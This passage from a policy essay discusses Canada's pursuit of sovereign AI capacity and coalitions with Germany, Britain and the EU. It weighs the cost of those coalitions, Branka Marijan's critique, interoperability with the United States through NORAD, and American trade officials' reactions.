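David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the United Nations and a former justice minister, explained the reasoning behind these agreements in a November interview for the Council on Foreign Relations. He said Canada does not "want to be reliant on hyperscalers that are south of the border". He sees the "real digital divide" as one of computing power, which a few companies have far more of than any government, even the American one.

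A country of Canada's size can't close that gap alone. The Council on Foreign Relations says Canada's response has three tracks: building some capacity at home, legislating against specific harms, and forming coalitions issue by issue. Carney calls the third "variable geometry". Canada might work with Germany on models, Britain on testing and the EU on trade, without waiting for one group of countries that agrees on everything.

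The Cohere merger is the best evidence that such coalitions can work. Canada and Germany each had an AI company that was small by American standards, and both governments accepted a combined one. Governments usually want the jobs and the headquarters at home, so the merger may be hard to repeat. Compute that Canada owns or shares with allies will also probably cost more than renting it from an American hyperscaler, and Ottawa could otherwise spend the difference on helping businesses use AI. Coalitions are therefore more likely to give Canada a fallback and a voice in setting standards than to match the American companies.

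In *Canada's AI Strategy Is Missing a Foreign Policy*, Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Waterloo, Ontario, argued in June that AI for All treats AI as a domestic economic matter while the United States and China treat it as a source of power. She called the Sovereign Technology Alliance the strategy's most promising geopolitical idea but said the government only "gestures toward" cooperation. She wanted shared computing infrastructure, joint research, common standards, and a plan for what Canada would do if a political crisis interrupted its supply of technology.

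Canada has since addressed part of this criticism. Since June, it has put money into joint projects with Germany and reached new agreements with Britain and the EU. But these agreements don't yet amount to a policy. Marijan asked how Canada would handle export controls and access to advanced computing, and the June cut-off showed why that matters. None of these partners could have restored Fable 5, and none has promised to lend Canada a model or computing time if there is another cut-off. A mutual promise to do so would be more useful than another joint statement. It would also be easy to test, since officials could practise switching a service from one country's supplier to another's.

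Marijan also warns that if allies each build their own AI to their own standards, their armed forces and intelligence agencies may be unable to exchange information between systems. For Canada this mostly concerns the United States, with which it runs NORAD. Both countries would be less safe if a sovereign Canadian system couldn't share a radar warning with the Americans.

The best argument that Canada's other partnerships can complement the American one is that they could make Canada more useful to the United States. Wiseman said on 2 December that "a strong, resilient Canada" would be a better partner. With its own cyber defenders, testers and backup AI models, Canada could keep its power grid running during an attack, and parts of that grid are connected to the American one. Charette stressed that Canada shares Washington's concerns about China. Verheul adds that Canada has more bargaining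 power in digital disputes when it acts with allies that have similar interests.

Not all American officials see it that way. Greer doubted in November that there was "a lot of juice left to squeeze" from Canada's trade with the EU, and was more troubled by the waivers Canada had given to Chinese steel and aluminum. An American negotiator who wants a say in Canada's future trade agreements presumably sees some of them as a threat.

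Canada's partnerships with the United States and other allies compete in some areas but not in others. British and American testers can both examine a model with Canadian help without either country losing business. The same is true of research and of a hospital's emergency backup system. Cloud contracts do compete, because a ministry that signs with a Canadian or German supplier doesn't sign with an American one. The US government can support sovereign AI in Canada at no cost to American companies until Canadians start moving their spending to other suppliers.
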